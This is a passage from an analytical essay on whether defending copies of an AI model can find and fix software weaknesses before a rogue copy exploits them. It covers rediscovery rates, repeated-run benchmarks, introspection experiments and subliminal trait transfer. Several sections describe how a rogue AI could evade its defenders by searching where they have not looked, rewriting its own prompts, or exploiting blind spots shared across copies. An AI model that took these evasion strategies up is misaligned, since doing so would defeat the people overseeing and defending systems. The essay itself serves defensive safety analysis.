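However, because the rogue needs only one weakness that the defenders have missed, the chance that it has at least one matters more than the expected number. If each side finds exactly five of the ten at random, the chance that the defenders have found all five of the rogue's is only 1 in 252. If each side finds nine, there is a 90 percent chance that the rogue has the one the defenders missed. With equal effort, the defenders are therefore in serious danger until they have found practically all of the weaknesses. They are much safer if they find nine and the rogue finds only one, because the rogue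 then has only a 10 percent chance of having one it can use. So the reply works only if the defenders have greater resources as well as equal ability.

The model also assumes that a vulnerability is worthless to the attacker once both sides have found it. That is true only if the defenders repair what they find, which may not be the case when a rogue faces its defending copies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes the result more carefully, saying that the attacker can use anything the defender has not "identified and fixed".

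Saturation, the point at which the defenders have covered everything, also has to be possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it is in missile defense, because if a ship fired enough interceptors to block every path, they would collide with one another. Software has no such crowding, but it may have another obstacle. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) cites Rice's theorem as a reason to doubt that anyone will be able to list every vulnerability. The theorem implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behavior. People can still prove that a particular program is free of a particular flaw, and the rogue's searches are subject to the same limit, but defenders cannot expect a general test for whether they are finished.

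Two other simplifications probably overstate the defenders' advantage in the later part of the curve. The first is that the number of vulnerabilities stays fixed, although programmers keep adding new ones. The second is that each unit of effort finds as many vulnerabilities as the last, although the remaining ones tend to be harder to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern. They add that the long run favors defense if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

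The remaining simplification is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Dropping it helps the defenders, because a discovery is useful to the attacker only if the defenders do not have it. Garfinkel and Dafoe report, from an analysis in their appendix, that more correlation between discoveries would favor the defender. They also suggest that highly optimized tools may produce more correlated discoveries than people do, and that this could offset the attacker's early gains from automation. Suppose, for example, that half of what the attacker finds is certain to be on the defenders' list and the rest overlaps only by chance. The expected number of discoveries that only the attacker has then falls from 2.5 to 1.25 at the peak.

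For copies of one model, this gain partly makes up for the overlap among the defenders' searches, if the rogue searches the way they do.

### From sparse to dense search

The model does not determine how far along the curve real defenders are. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026), Timothée Chauvin, who also co-wrote Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), places people searching by hand near the start. Chauvin describes human searching as *sparse sampling*. There is far more software than anyone has time to examine, so attackers and defenders each look at a small part of it, and seldom the same part. An attacker's arsenal consists of what the attacker has found and defenders have not, so defenders who search by hand remove almost nothing from it.

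Automation did not change this at first. The main automated method, fuzzing, feeds a program unusual inputs to see whether it fails. It takes a lot of work to set up for each program, and very little of the code in many important programs has been fuzzed. An AI model needs much less preparation. Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's partners access to Mythos Preview, applied the model to a wide range of important software. Chauvin sees this as the beginning of *dense sampling*, in which defenders examine nearly everything and the attacker's supply of exploitable flaws shrinks toward zero. The effect should be even stronger when developers search new code before they release it.

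Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, probably found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model can find as many in the same version of that code, because fewer than a third are left. Chauvin gives two main reasons. Nobody had searched most of this code with earlier models, so many of the thousands of new discoveries were easy ones. Severe vulnerabilities are also often simple to spot for anyone who reads the right code while looking for them.

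Chauvin acknowledges that the figure is a best guess. Nobody can check it directly without knowing how many vulnerabilities remain, and it covers only the code that the model reviewed. Chauvin expects exceptions for certain memory errors, *race conditions* (flaws that depend on the exact timing of events) and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Chauvin is least sure how many of the cryptographic weaknesses remain to be found.

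Even if the estimate is right, finding 70 to 80 percent of severe vulnerabilities is some way short of saturation. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, an attacker who independently found the same share would have zero days amounting to 16 to 21 percent of all severe vulnerabilities. That is down from the formula's peak of 25 percent, but in a program with ten such flaws it would still mean about two zero days.

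An attacker using the same AI model would probably do worse than that. In a footnote, Chauvin offers the intuition, without measurements, that attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model would be "quite correlated", which is good for defense. Chauvin adds that attackers can reduce the overlap on purpose. Public reports show which parts of many open-source programs fuzzing has covered, and attackers concentrate on the rest. A rogue copy could do something similar if it knew where the defending copies had searched, which it might if it had once worked on the defense.

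Chauvin is optimistic only about finding vulnerabilities, and only in the long run. Chauvin expects a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027 because many users install patches late or never. Chauvin also expects AI that writes attack programs or breaks into live networks to favor attackers.

### An illustration with a hundred weaknesses

Two searches can find many of the same weaknesses even if neither influences the other, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. The following numbers are invented to show how much this matters.

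Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, ten easy to find and ninety hard. Each time a copy of a model searches the system, it has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy weakness and a 1 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, a search finds nine easy weaknesses and 0.9 hard ones, or 9.9 in all.

Now a second copy searches in the same way, with its own luck. It finds about 82 percent of what the first one found:

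(10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.01²) / 9.9 ≈ 0.82

If all 100 weaknesses were equally hard to find, and a search still found 9.9 of them on average, the second copy would find only about 10 percent of what the first copy found. The copies are equally capable in both cases, but in the first case most of what either copy finds comes from the same short list.

Suppose the rogue makes one search, and the defenders repair everything that they find. The table shows how many weaknesses the rogue can expect to have that the defenders do not:

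| Defending searches | Rogue's expected unmatched finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.006 |

The first defending search removes most of the danger because it eliminates nearly all the easy weaknesses. Progress is then slow for a while. After a hundred searches, each hard weakness still has a 37 percent chance of being open, and the rogue has about a 28 percent chance of holding at least one that the defenders missed. By 500 searches, the danger is nearly gone.

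The rogue can also search more than once. If the defenders always search ten times as much as the rogue, the expected number of weaknesses that only the rogue finds rises from 0.81 (ten searches against one) to 3.15 (100 against ten), then falls to 0.0025 (1,000 against 100). Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same rise and fall. A defender with a fixed advantage in computing power may therefore be worse off for a time as both sides' budgets grow.

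The result depends heavily on how many weaknesses there are and how hard they are to find. If there are a million weaknesses instead of 100, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in any one search, the defenders are back in Brian's position. The rogue's single search finds one weakness on average. A thousand defending searches have only about a 0.1 percent chance of having found any particular weakness, so the rogue keeps about 99.9 percent of its expected finds. The defending copies could have found every weakness that the rogue finds, as the dilemma requires, but that ability hardly helps them.

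The result also depends on each weakness being equally hard for both sides to find. In the example with 100 weaknesses and 100 defending searches, suppose the rogue's instructions or later training lead it to look in the right place for one of the hard weaknesses. If this gives it a 90 percent chance of finding that weakness, its expected number of unmatched finds doubles, from 0.33 to about 0.66. If the defending copies have no chance of finding that weakness, the rogue has a 90 percent chance of holding a usable one, however many times the defenders search.

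The defenders benefit from being copies only if most of the weaknesses the rogue can find lie within a set small enough for them to search thoroughly, and if they are about as likely as the rogue to look in each place. Measuring how much repeated searches overlap can help show whether these conditions hold.

### From "could have found" to "repaired in time"

Even with a favorable answer, the dilemma shows only that a defending copy *could have found* the weakness. To stop the rogue, some copy must actually have been told to look and have found it.

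Defenders must then recognize the weakness. A copy may notice odd behavior in a program and dismiss it as harmless, or report it among thousands of other findings that nobody has time to read. Chauvin notes that organizations often have backlogs of tens of thousands of known vulnerabilities, largely because deciding which ones are urgent takes so much labor. AI systems can help by building a working demonstration of each attack to show people that the danger is real.

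Finally, defenders have to fix the weakness before the rogue strikes. The security blog Shostack + Friends reports that vulnerability finding is growing very quickly in 2026 and fixing is not keeping pace, and it warns that every change to a program may introduce a new problem.

Losses at each of these steps multiply. Suppose that defending copies find 99 percent of the weaknesses a rogue could find, and that people recognize 95 percent of those as dangerous and repair 90 percent of the recognized ones in time. Together they would close about 85 percent. If a rogue found ten weaknesses, and the chances were independent for each, the defenders would have closed all ten only about 19 percent of the time. Finding every weakness would raise that to about 21 percent, while repairing every recognized weakness in time would raise it to about 54 percent.

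## Do separate searches by the same AI find the same weaknesses?

Defending copies of an AI can stop a rogue copy from using a weakness only if they find it too. The chance of that depends on how much their searches overlap with the rogue's. Nobody has measured this overlap. The closest evidence comes from software, where researchers have run the same model on the same code several times and compared the flaws it reported.

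### How often people found the same flaws

Before AI did much of the searching, governments already cared whether separate searches would find the same software flaws. A government that knows of a flaw can report it to the developer or keep it secret for spying, and keeping it secret is riskier if someone else is likely to find it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organization RAND, examined about 200 exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to attack a system. The exploits came from a private group's stockpile covering 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and published less than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities in a typical 90-day period, 5.7 percent in a typical year, and about 40 percent over all 14 years, so a rediscovery rate means little without a time period.

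Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) first estimated in *Taking Stock* that two or more parties independently find 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that this was too high because they had counted automatic reports from Google's own testing software and repeat reports from the same person as rediscoveries. The revised version of *Taking Stock*, by Herr and colleagues, puts the rate at 12.7 percent of 2,679 vulnerabilities, with 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android.

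The revised rate is still more than twice RAND's, probably because the two studies compared different searchers. Ablon and Bogart compared one private group with everyone who published. They suggest that private searchers want different flaws and use different methods, such as reading code by hand where others run automatic tests. Herr and colleagues compared people who all reported to the same developers, often after using the same tools. Their count also stops when the developer releases a fix, because nobody gains much by reporting the flaw after that, so the true rate is probably higher than they recorded.

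RAND's own data also narrow the gap. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half after the group found the vulnerability, which equals a loss of 17 percent a year. Some of these exploits may have stopped working for reasons other than rediscovery, such as a rewrite of the code. But someone else seems more likely to find a flaw soon after its first discovery than after it has stayed secret for years.

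Herr and colleagues also found that more than 60 percent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, although fixes prevented many later ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs for bug reports, told the researchers that 16.9 percent of its most severe vulnerabilities had more than one finder, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 percent at the next two levels of severity. If the same holds for AI, overlap between searches will be lowest for the most severe flaws, which are the ones an attacker most wants.

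### Duplicate reports in 2026

Software developers now repeatedly receive the same bug reports from people who use AI. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 that the kernel's security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. In a note quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Torvalds wrote that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume that "somebody else found it too".

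Developers on the oss-security mailing list had discussed the same problem a few weeks earlier. They normally keep a reported flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but some doubted that this still made sense. One argued that developers should treat a flaw found by AI as already public, because any AI will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question. Greg KH (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that kernel developers were getting duplicate reports from different groups within the few days it takes to add a fix.

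Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, gave the only number in that discussion, estimating that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had been reported more than once. The invalid reports had so far all been wrong in different ways.

These accounts support the view that people who use the same AI find the same flaws. However, duplicates are weak evidence that any two particular searches will overlap, because the number of duplicates also depends on how many people are searching. Suppose that 75 people search a program separately, and each has a 1 percent chance of finding any given flaw. Nobody will find about 47 percent of the flaws, and about a third of the flaws that are found will have two or more finders, as at Samba. Yet if one person finds a flaw, the chance that any other particular person has found it is still 1 percent.

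A developer in that position would keep seeing duplicates while nearly half the flaws remained open. Nobody knows how many people search Samba or how likely each is to succeed, so the example shows only that Bagnall's third could occur even if individual searches overlap very little. Measuring that overlap requires repeating a search under controlled conditions.

### The same model, run again

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently Claude models find flaws in ten small JavaScript programs. They ran five combinations of model and effort setting five times each on every program. They compared the results with a list of 44 flaws from a conventional scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. The list is neither complete nor independent, so the study measures agreement with Snyk's product and provides little evidence about accuracy.

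When a model found a flaw on Snyk's list, it usually found it every time. The researchers counted 158 such matches, treating each combination of model and setting separately, and 134 of them (85 percent) appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 issues that were not on the list. Only 22 (14 percent) appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one.

False flaws can recur across runs just as real ones can, although Bagnall's experience might suggest otherwise. The extra reports seem to have included both. In one program, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. Snyk's scanner had missed it, and Tal and colleagues think it was probably real. In another program, all 25 runs also reported an SQL injection, but the suspect function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. All the runs had made the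 same mistake, so anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would have been wrong.

Repeated runs also missed the same flaws. In all five runs on the largest program, Claude Opus 4.6 on its high setting missed every listed path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Another run of the same kind would probably not have helped. The test may make the models look more consistent than they are, because it gave a run credit for naming the right type of flaw even if the run pointed to the wrong place.

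A stricter test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), comes from AISLE, which sells AI systems that find vulnerabilities. It uses 95 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI had found in eight open-source projects. The test gave ten small or inexpensive models the vulnerable code and the names of the files to examine, and ran each model four times with a security briefing about the code and four times without. A larger model graded each report without being shown which model wrote it, and gave credit only if the report identified the right code, cause, conditions of attack and consequence.

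On average, a single run found 68 percent of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. A model found only 38 percent of these flaws in all four runs.

These results give a rough idea of how a rogue would do against three copies of itself. Four runs found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one run, depending on the model. Each extra run adds less than the one before, so the fourth added at most about four to seven. If three runs had belonged to defending copies and the fourth to a rogue, the rogue would have found, on average, at most that many vulnerabilities that the defenders missed. Even this small share of the 95 could be enough, because a rogue may need only one vulnerability.

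Simecek and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the same model agreed more than would be expected from the model's overall skill, the difficulty of each flaw and independent chance. Each model apparently tends to notice or overlook particular flaws, regardless of how hard they are in general. The overlap would probably be lower in a real search, because an AI had already found every flaw in the test and the models were told which files to read.

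Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, removed both advantages by having models search about 150 files of a program in commercial use whose vulnerabilities were not public. They ran the search on DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs, and tried 24 combinations of model and supporting software twice each. The 48 runs found 265 distinct security flaws, counted after a model from another family had reviewed the reports and tests had confirmed that the attacks worked.

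For each combination, Galea Curmi and Wilde divided the number of flaws that both runs found by the number that at least one run found. The result, s, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. If both runs find equally many flaws, the share of one run's findings that the other also has is

overlap = 2s / (1 + s)

which gives a range from 52 to 91 percent. Even at the top of that range, a run that found 100 flaws would include about nine that its twin missed.

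The most productive model, GLM-5.3, was in the middle of the range. It found 121 flaws per run on average and 160 across its two runs, so both runs found 82 of the same flaws. If a rogue copy and a defending copy had each done one run, the rogue would have found about 39 confirmed flaws that the defender missed.

Some of the differences between runs came more from how the models judged their findings than from what they found. Each model reviewed its own reports before the researchers counted them, and it sometimes discarded correct ones. With each item counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 real flaws and ordinary bugs and discarded 455 that they had correctly identified. A defending copy may therefore find the same weakness as the rogue but discard it instead of reporting it.

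### Different models on the same code

Echo, a software security company, reported a far lower figure in November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 examine the same three open-source packages, and the models reported 121 potential issues between them. Only one issue appeared in all three models' reports, 20 appeared in two, and 100 appeared in just one.

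Echo's experiment is poor evidence for its researcher Yuval Saggie's conclusion that a defender who uses one model may never see the flaw that an attacker finds with another. The conclusion may be true, but each model ran only once, so we can't tell how much two runs of the same model would have agreed. In Snyk's test, about half of the issues outside the reference list appeared in only one of a model's five runs, so much of the disagreement in Echo's test may have come from variation between runs rather than differences between models. Most of the issues Echo reported were also unconfirmed. Echo ran automatic attack tests on 55 findings that the models had rated serious, and 42 passed, some of them possibly duplicates.

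The models also differed on what counts as a flaw. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behavior. Two models can therefore find the same issue and still produce different lists of flaws.

The results are less extreme for confirmed flaws. In the DeepSec experiment, 38 of the 265 flaws (14 percent) were found by only one model, although the 48 runs gave a second model many chances to find each one. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 60 percent of the flaws in its two runs.

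HoF-Bench allows a direct comparison between repeating one model and mixing several. These are the results for runs in which the models had the security briefing:

| Runs | Vulnerabilities found, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Four runs of the best model, GPT-5.6 luna | 65 |
| One run from each of the four best models | 68 on average |
| Four runs from each of three inexpensive models | 70 |
| Four runs from each of all ten models | 84 |

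Over four runs, mixing the models found only three more vulnerabilities than using a single model. The cost savings were larger, with the twelve runs by inexpensive models costing $66 and the four runs of GPT-5.6 luna costing $128. The best model's four runs missed 19 vulnerabilities that the full set of models found.

Defenders can use a mixture of models to catch flaws that copies of the rogue would overlook, and the DeepSec results suggest how well this might work. Only one of the 24 combinations found each of 38 flaws, an average of about 1.6 per combination, while a typical run found about 70 flaws. So if the rogue were one of these models and the defenders had run all the others twice, the rogue would have found one or two flaws on average that the defenders had missed. The defenders could have reduced that number further by also running copies of the rogue's model. The number varies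 widely between models, because a strong model is likely to have more exclusive finds than a weak one.

### Easy flaws and lucky finds

The duplicate reports and the inconsistent runs can both occur if flaws differ widely in difficulty, as in the invented example with 100 weaknesses. The easy ones account for most of the duplicates, and the harder ones turn up in one run but not the next. HoF-Bench shows this pattern with real vulnerabilities. With the briefing, all ten models found the same 21 and missed the same 11.

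The programming language made a large difference to how many models found a vulnerability. Of the 21 vulnerabilities that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common in web applications. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, the language of much of the internet's basic infrastructure. The difference remained among flaws of the same broad kind. On average, a failure to check a user's identity or permissions was found by 8.1 of the ten models in JavaScript code, 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. Simecek and colleagues speculate that the evidence for a flaw in a web application is often inside the file being examined, while a flaw in C may depend on what many earlier steps in the program have done.

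So defenders cannot judge their coverage just by repeating a search. Suppose a company runs GLM-5.3 twice on the program from the DeepSec experiment, and the second run finds 82 of the first run's 121 flaws, or 68 percent. If every flaw were equally easy to find and the runs were independent, one run would find about 68 percent of all the program's flaws, and the program would contain about 178 (121 / 0.68). But the 24 combinations found at least 265, so one run had found at most 46 percent.

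The error arises because both runs tend to find the flaws that are easy for GLM-5.3. They therefore agree well, and flaws the model hardly ever notices don't affect the comparison. A company that tested its defense only against copies of its own model would make the same mistake. It would be right about a rogue copy that searched in exactly the same way, but overconfident about any other attacker, including a rogue copy that had found a different way to search.

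### Whether the supply runs out

Low overlap would matter less if defenders could find nearly everything. Two well-known projects tried Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, with very different results.

One was curl, a widely used program for transferring files. Mythos Preview scanned its 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. The developers decided that four were mistakes or had no effect on security, and that the fifth was minor. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates that people have changed each line at least four times on average. The developers had also already made hundreds of fixes using other AI tools.

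The other was the Firefox browser. Its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423.

Both results would make sense if earlier searches had already removed most of the weaknesses AI could find in curl, while Firefox, a more complex program, had more left. In that case, thorough searching does eventually leave AI few weaknesses to find, and other programs might look like curl after a few years of it.

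But a scan may also find almost nothing because the searcher can't detect the flaws that remain. In HoF-Bench, the vulnerabilities that all ten models missed included subtle errors in how curl checks security certificates. AISLE's AI system had found these errors, but a company that relied on any of the ten models would have had no sign of them. Mythos Preview is a much stronger model than those ten and may have fewer such gaps. People were also still finding flaws in curl shortly before the scan. Stenberg reported in April that curl was receiving more and better security reports, and that a larger share of them proved to be real than in 2024, before the wave of AI reports.

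Searching the same version of Firefox again with a different model or method would better test whether the supply of weaknesses is running out, but neither result comes from such a search. The DeepSec experiment comes closer. Galea Curmi and Wilde's complete list of confirmed items, including ordinary bugs, has 841 entries. The 48 main runs, which used 24 combinations of model and software twice each on a program of about 150 files, missed 65 of them.

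Large programs may hold far more flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that turned known mistakes into 135 rules and checked the Linux kernel against them. The rules flagged 22,568 places. People reviewed 400 of these and confirmed 246 as vulnerabilities. If the 400 were typical, the total would be almost 14,000, although the researchers may have chosen to review the more promising ones. With that many flaws, attackers and defenders could search for months without finding many of the same ones. But when flaws follow a common pattern, defenders can find and fix them in bulk.

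Experts can also study a target for a long time without finding all its weaknesses. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, 2026, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies worked separately, but they named no algorithms and did not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weaknesses. The timing suggests only that the two companies' models became capable of this kind of discovery at about the same time.

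### Searching where the defenders have not

None of the searchers in these measurements were trying to avoid one another. Attackers sometimes do, as in Chauvin's example of fuzzing. Ablon and Bogart advise private exploit developers who want to stay ahead of automatic testing to examine the most complex parts of a program, or in one researcher's words "the most annoying" ones. They also report that when someone publishes a vulnerability, other researchers crowd into the same part of the code to look for more, which raises the overlap there and leaves fewer searchers for other parts. An attacker who follows the published fixes can see where others are searching and look elsewhere.

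A rogue AI could do the same, and the results on C suggest one place it might start. It could also search familiar code with different instructions. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that a model's instructions strongly affect what it finds. With a short prompt that asked for vulnerabilities, GLM-5.1 found 30.5 confirmed flaws per run. With a detailed prompt that listed types of flaw and explained how to rule out false alarms, it found 71.5. If the defenders had used the short prompt and a rogue with the same weights had written itself the longer one, the rogue would have found more than twice as many flaws.

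Extra information can also change the kind of flaw a model finds. When the researchers added a map of which functions in the program call which others, the models reported fewer passwords and keys exposed in log files and more flaws that let an attacker make the server send requests to places it should not. In some cases the total hardly changed, so a defender who tracked only the number of findings would have missed the shift.

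Defending copies can vary their searches too, and they have more computing power for it. They can use different prompts, models and kinds of supporting information, and record which parts of the code each search has covered. A rogue AI has to guess which variations they have left out, unless it can read that record.

Defenders can also leave less to chance by dividing the work. Wu and colleagues' system, BugStone-E2E, turned the fixes for past vulnerabilities into 1,033 rules. Given a new program, it lists every place that matches a rule, removes the clearly harmless ones, and assigns a separate AI agent to each of the rest. An agent may still misjudge the place it examines, but the system does not rely on an agent finding that place by chance. In 14 programs, it produced 644 findings that the researchers could support by running the code.

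The method is designed for mistakes that recur across programs and are visible near the line where they occur. It doesn't cover one-off design errors or faulty configurations, so an attacker who knew that the defenders relied on such rules would have good reason to look for these flaws.

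## Can copies find flaws they cannot see in themselves?

A model that searches software is examining something outside itself. A rogue could also exploit flaws in the defending copies, and the case for the attacker includes the premise that copies cannot see some of these flaws from the inside. How much that matters depends on which of three abilities the copies lack:

- *Introspection* is reporting on one's own internal states or tendencies without testing one's behavior from outside.
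- *Recognition* is noticing a flaw when shown an example of it, such as a wrong answer or a corrupted set of training data.
- *Outside testing* is finding a flaw by trying many inputs on another copy and checking the results.

Writers often can't say which words they overuse, but they can find out by counting the words in their drafts. Similarly, a copy that cannot introspect might still find a flaw by testing another copy, but only if it can recognize when the other copy has failed.

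### Looking inward

In the best-known introspection experiments, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in Claude models and asked whether they noticed. While a model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produced, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a question about "injected thoughts". A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept.

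Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable settings. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected its answer even though the model did not report it.

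The model had also been warned. When Lindsey gave no warning and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had detected the injection. Defending copies with an unknown flaw would be in a similar position, since nobody could tell them what to look for.

Even the successes may not be introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which could tell injections from ordinary trials, often reported an injection in these trials too. They still could not tell an injection from an altered prompt when the question offered "altered prompt" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. That ability would still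 be useful to defenders, but a flaw that a model has had since training may not register as odd.

Models may, however, detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined whether the training that teaches assistants to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having internal states. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations associated with refusal from Google's Gemma 3 27B, its detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) raised detection by changing the prompt instead. After a Qwen model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

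An outside tool can sometimes detect what a model cannot report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time and the model 11.1 percent, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model (the version before it became an assistant), the figures were 99.1 and 89.6 percent. But when the researchers disturbed a different layer, the finished model's score was only 37.7 percent.

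So a model's failure to report something doesn't mean the information is missing. But the classifier had an advantage, because it learned from hundreds of labeled examples. Defenders could produce such examples for a disturbance they create themselves, but not for a flaw that nobody has thought of.

### Describing trained habits

A habit acquired in training is closer to a real flaw than a disturbance inserted a moment ago. Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models new tendencies through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, and then asked the models about themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recounts that the models could sometimes describe these tendencies without having been told about them. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites a related result by Vaugrante and colleagues, whose models rated themselves as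 more harmful after training made them more harmful, and as less harmful after further training reversed the change.

It is unclear whether such models have access to information about themselves that other models lack. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same data. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reported that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes a study of judgments about language in which models' advantage in describing themselves came mostly from similarity, since a very similar model did about as well.

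The distinction matters less in a contest between copies than it does to philosophers. Whatever a defending copy correctly reports about its trained habits is also true of the rogue copy, unless later training or instructions changed those habits.

Developers can also train a model to report its habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known habit, then trained a single small add-on that made each variant describe its own. They tested it on variants that were not used to train the add-on. With Qwen3 14B, the largest of three Qwen models tested, these variants described their habits correctly 77.3 percent of the time with the add-on and less than 10 percent of the time without it.

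The add-on worked less well on habits that the original model already had. When Shenoy and colleagues introduced two habits after training the add-on, the models described them 22 and 26 percent of the time. When the original model had the same habits from the start, the rates were 8 and 10 percent. Shared blind spots are like the habits in the second case, since every copy has them from the start. Without the add-on, the rate was zero. Even 8 percent is a great improvement on that, because defenders can ask a hundred times, though they then have to sort the true reports from the invented ones.

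Another test used a model with 52 related habits, all serving a hidden aim of exploiting the system that scored its answers. The model admitted 16 of these habits with the add-on and 2 without it, but it never stated the aim. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied the method to eight fine-tuned models and found that report rates varied by model, from zero to 100 percent.

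### Recognizing an error

Models are much better at correcting a mistake when it seems to be someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors in two places, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the model's own unfinished answer. Some of the errors were as simple as a wrong sum. The difference between the two cases is what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

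blind spot = 1 − (success rate with its own error / success rate with the user's error)

A model succeeds if it reaches the right answer despite the error. Its blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error is its own rather than the user's, so a fall from 80 percent to 28 percent is a blind spot of 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models and was 41.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

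Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, so these models evidently had the knowledge to correct the errors but did not use it. Tsui traces the problem to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting themselves. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and their training examples contain many more corrections, so current leading models may have a much smaller blind spot.

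This seems encouraging for using copies as defenders, because a copy can treat another copy's work as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this approach for ordinary work, with one session producing a document and a fresh session reviewing it.

But models find it harder to recognize errors they make naturally than errors a researcher plants. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the same model as if it came from outside. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. For some of the mistakes they missed, the models may not have known the right answer. The result is the same for defenders, because a copy that reviews the work will usually miss what the first copy missed.

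Outside evidence helps a copy find flaws more than a fresh look does. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, found no study in which models had corrected themselves on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. Correction worked well when reliable feedback came from elsewhere, such as from a program that runs the code. The survey is old, but it suggests that defenders can still benefit from running the code, because a copy that misses an error in another copy's code may see it once the code crashes.

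### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

Recognition fails more completely in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
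2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in a small Qwen model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misalignment, a tendency to act against people's wishes or interests, also passed from teacher to student.

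Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' shared starting weights. Acquiring a trait changes a teacher's weights slightly, which changes everything it writes, including its numbers. Training a student on those numbers adjusts the student's weights so that it produces similar numbers. If both models started from the same weights, this adjustment is partly in the same direction as the teacher's change, so the student acquires the trait too.

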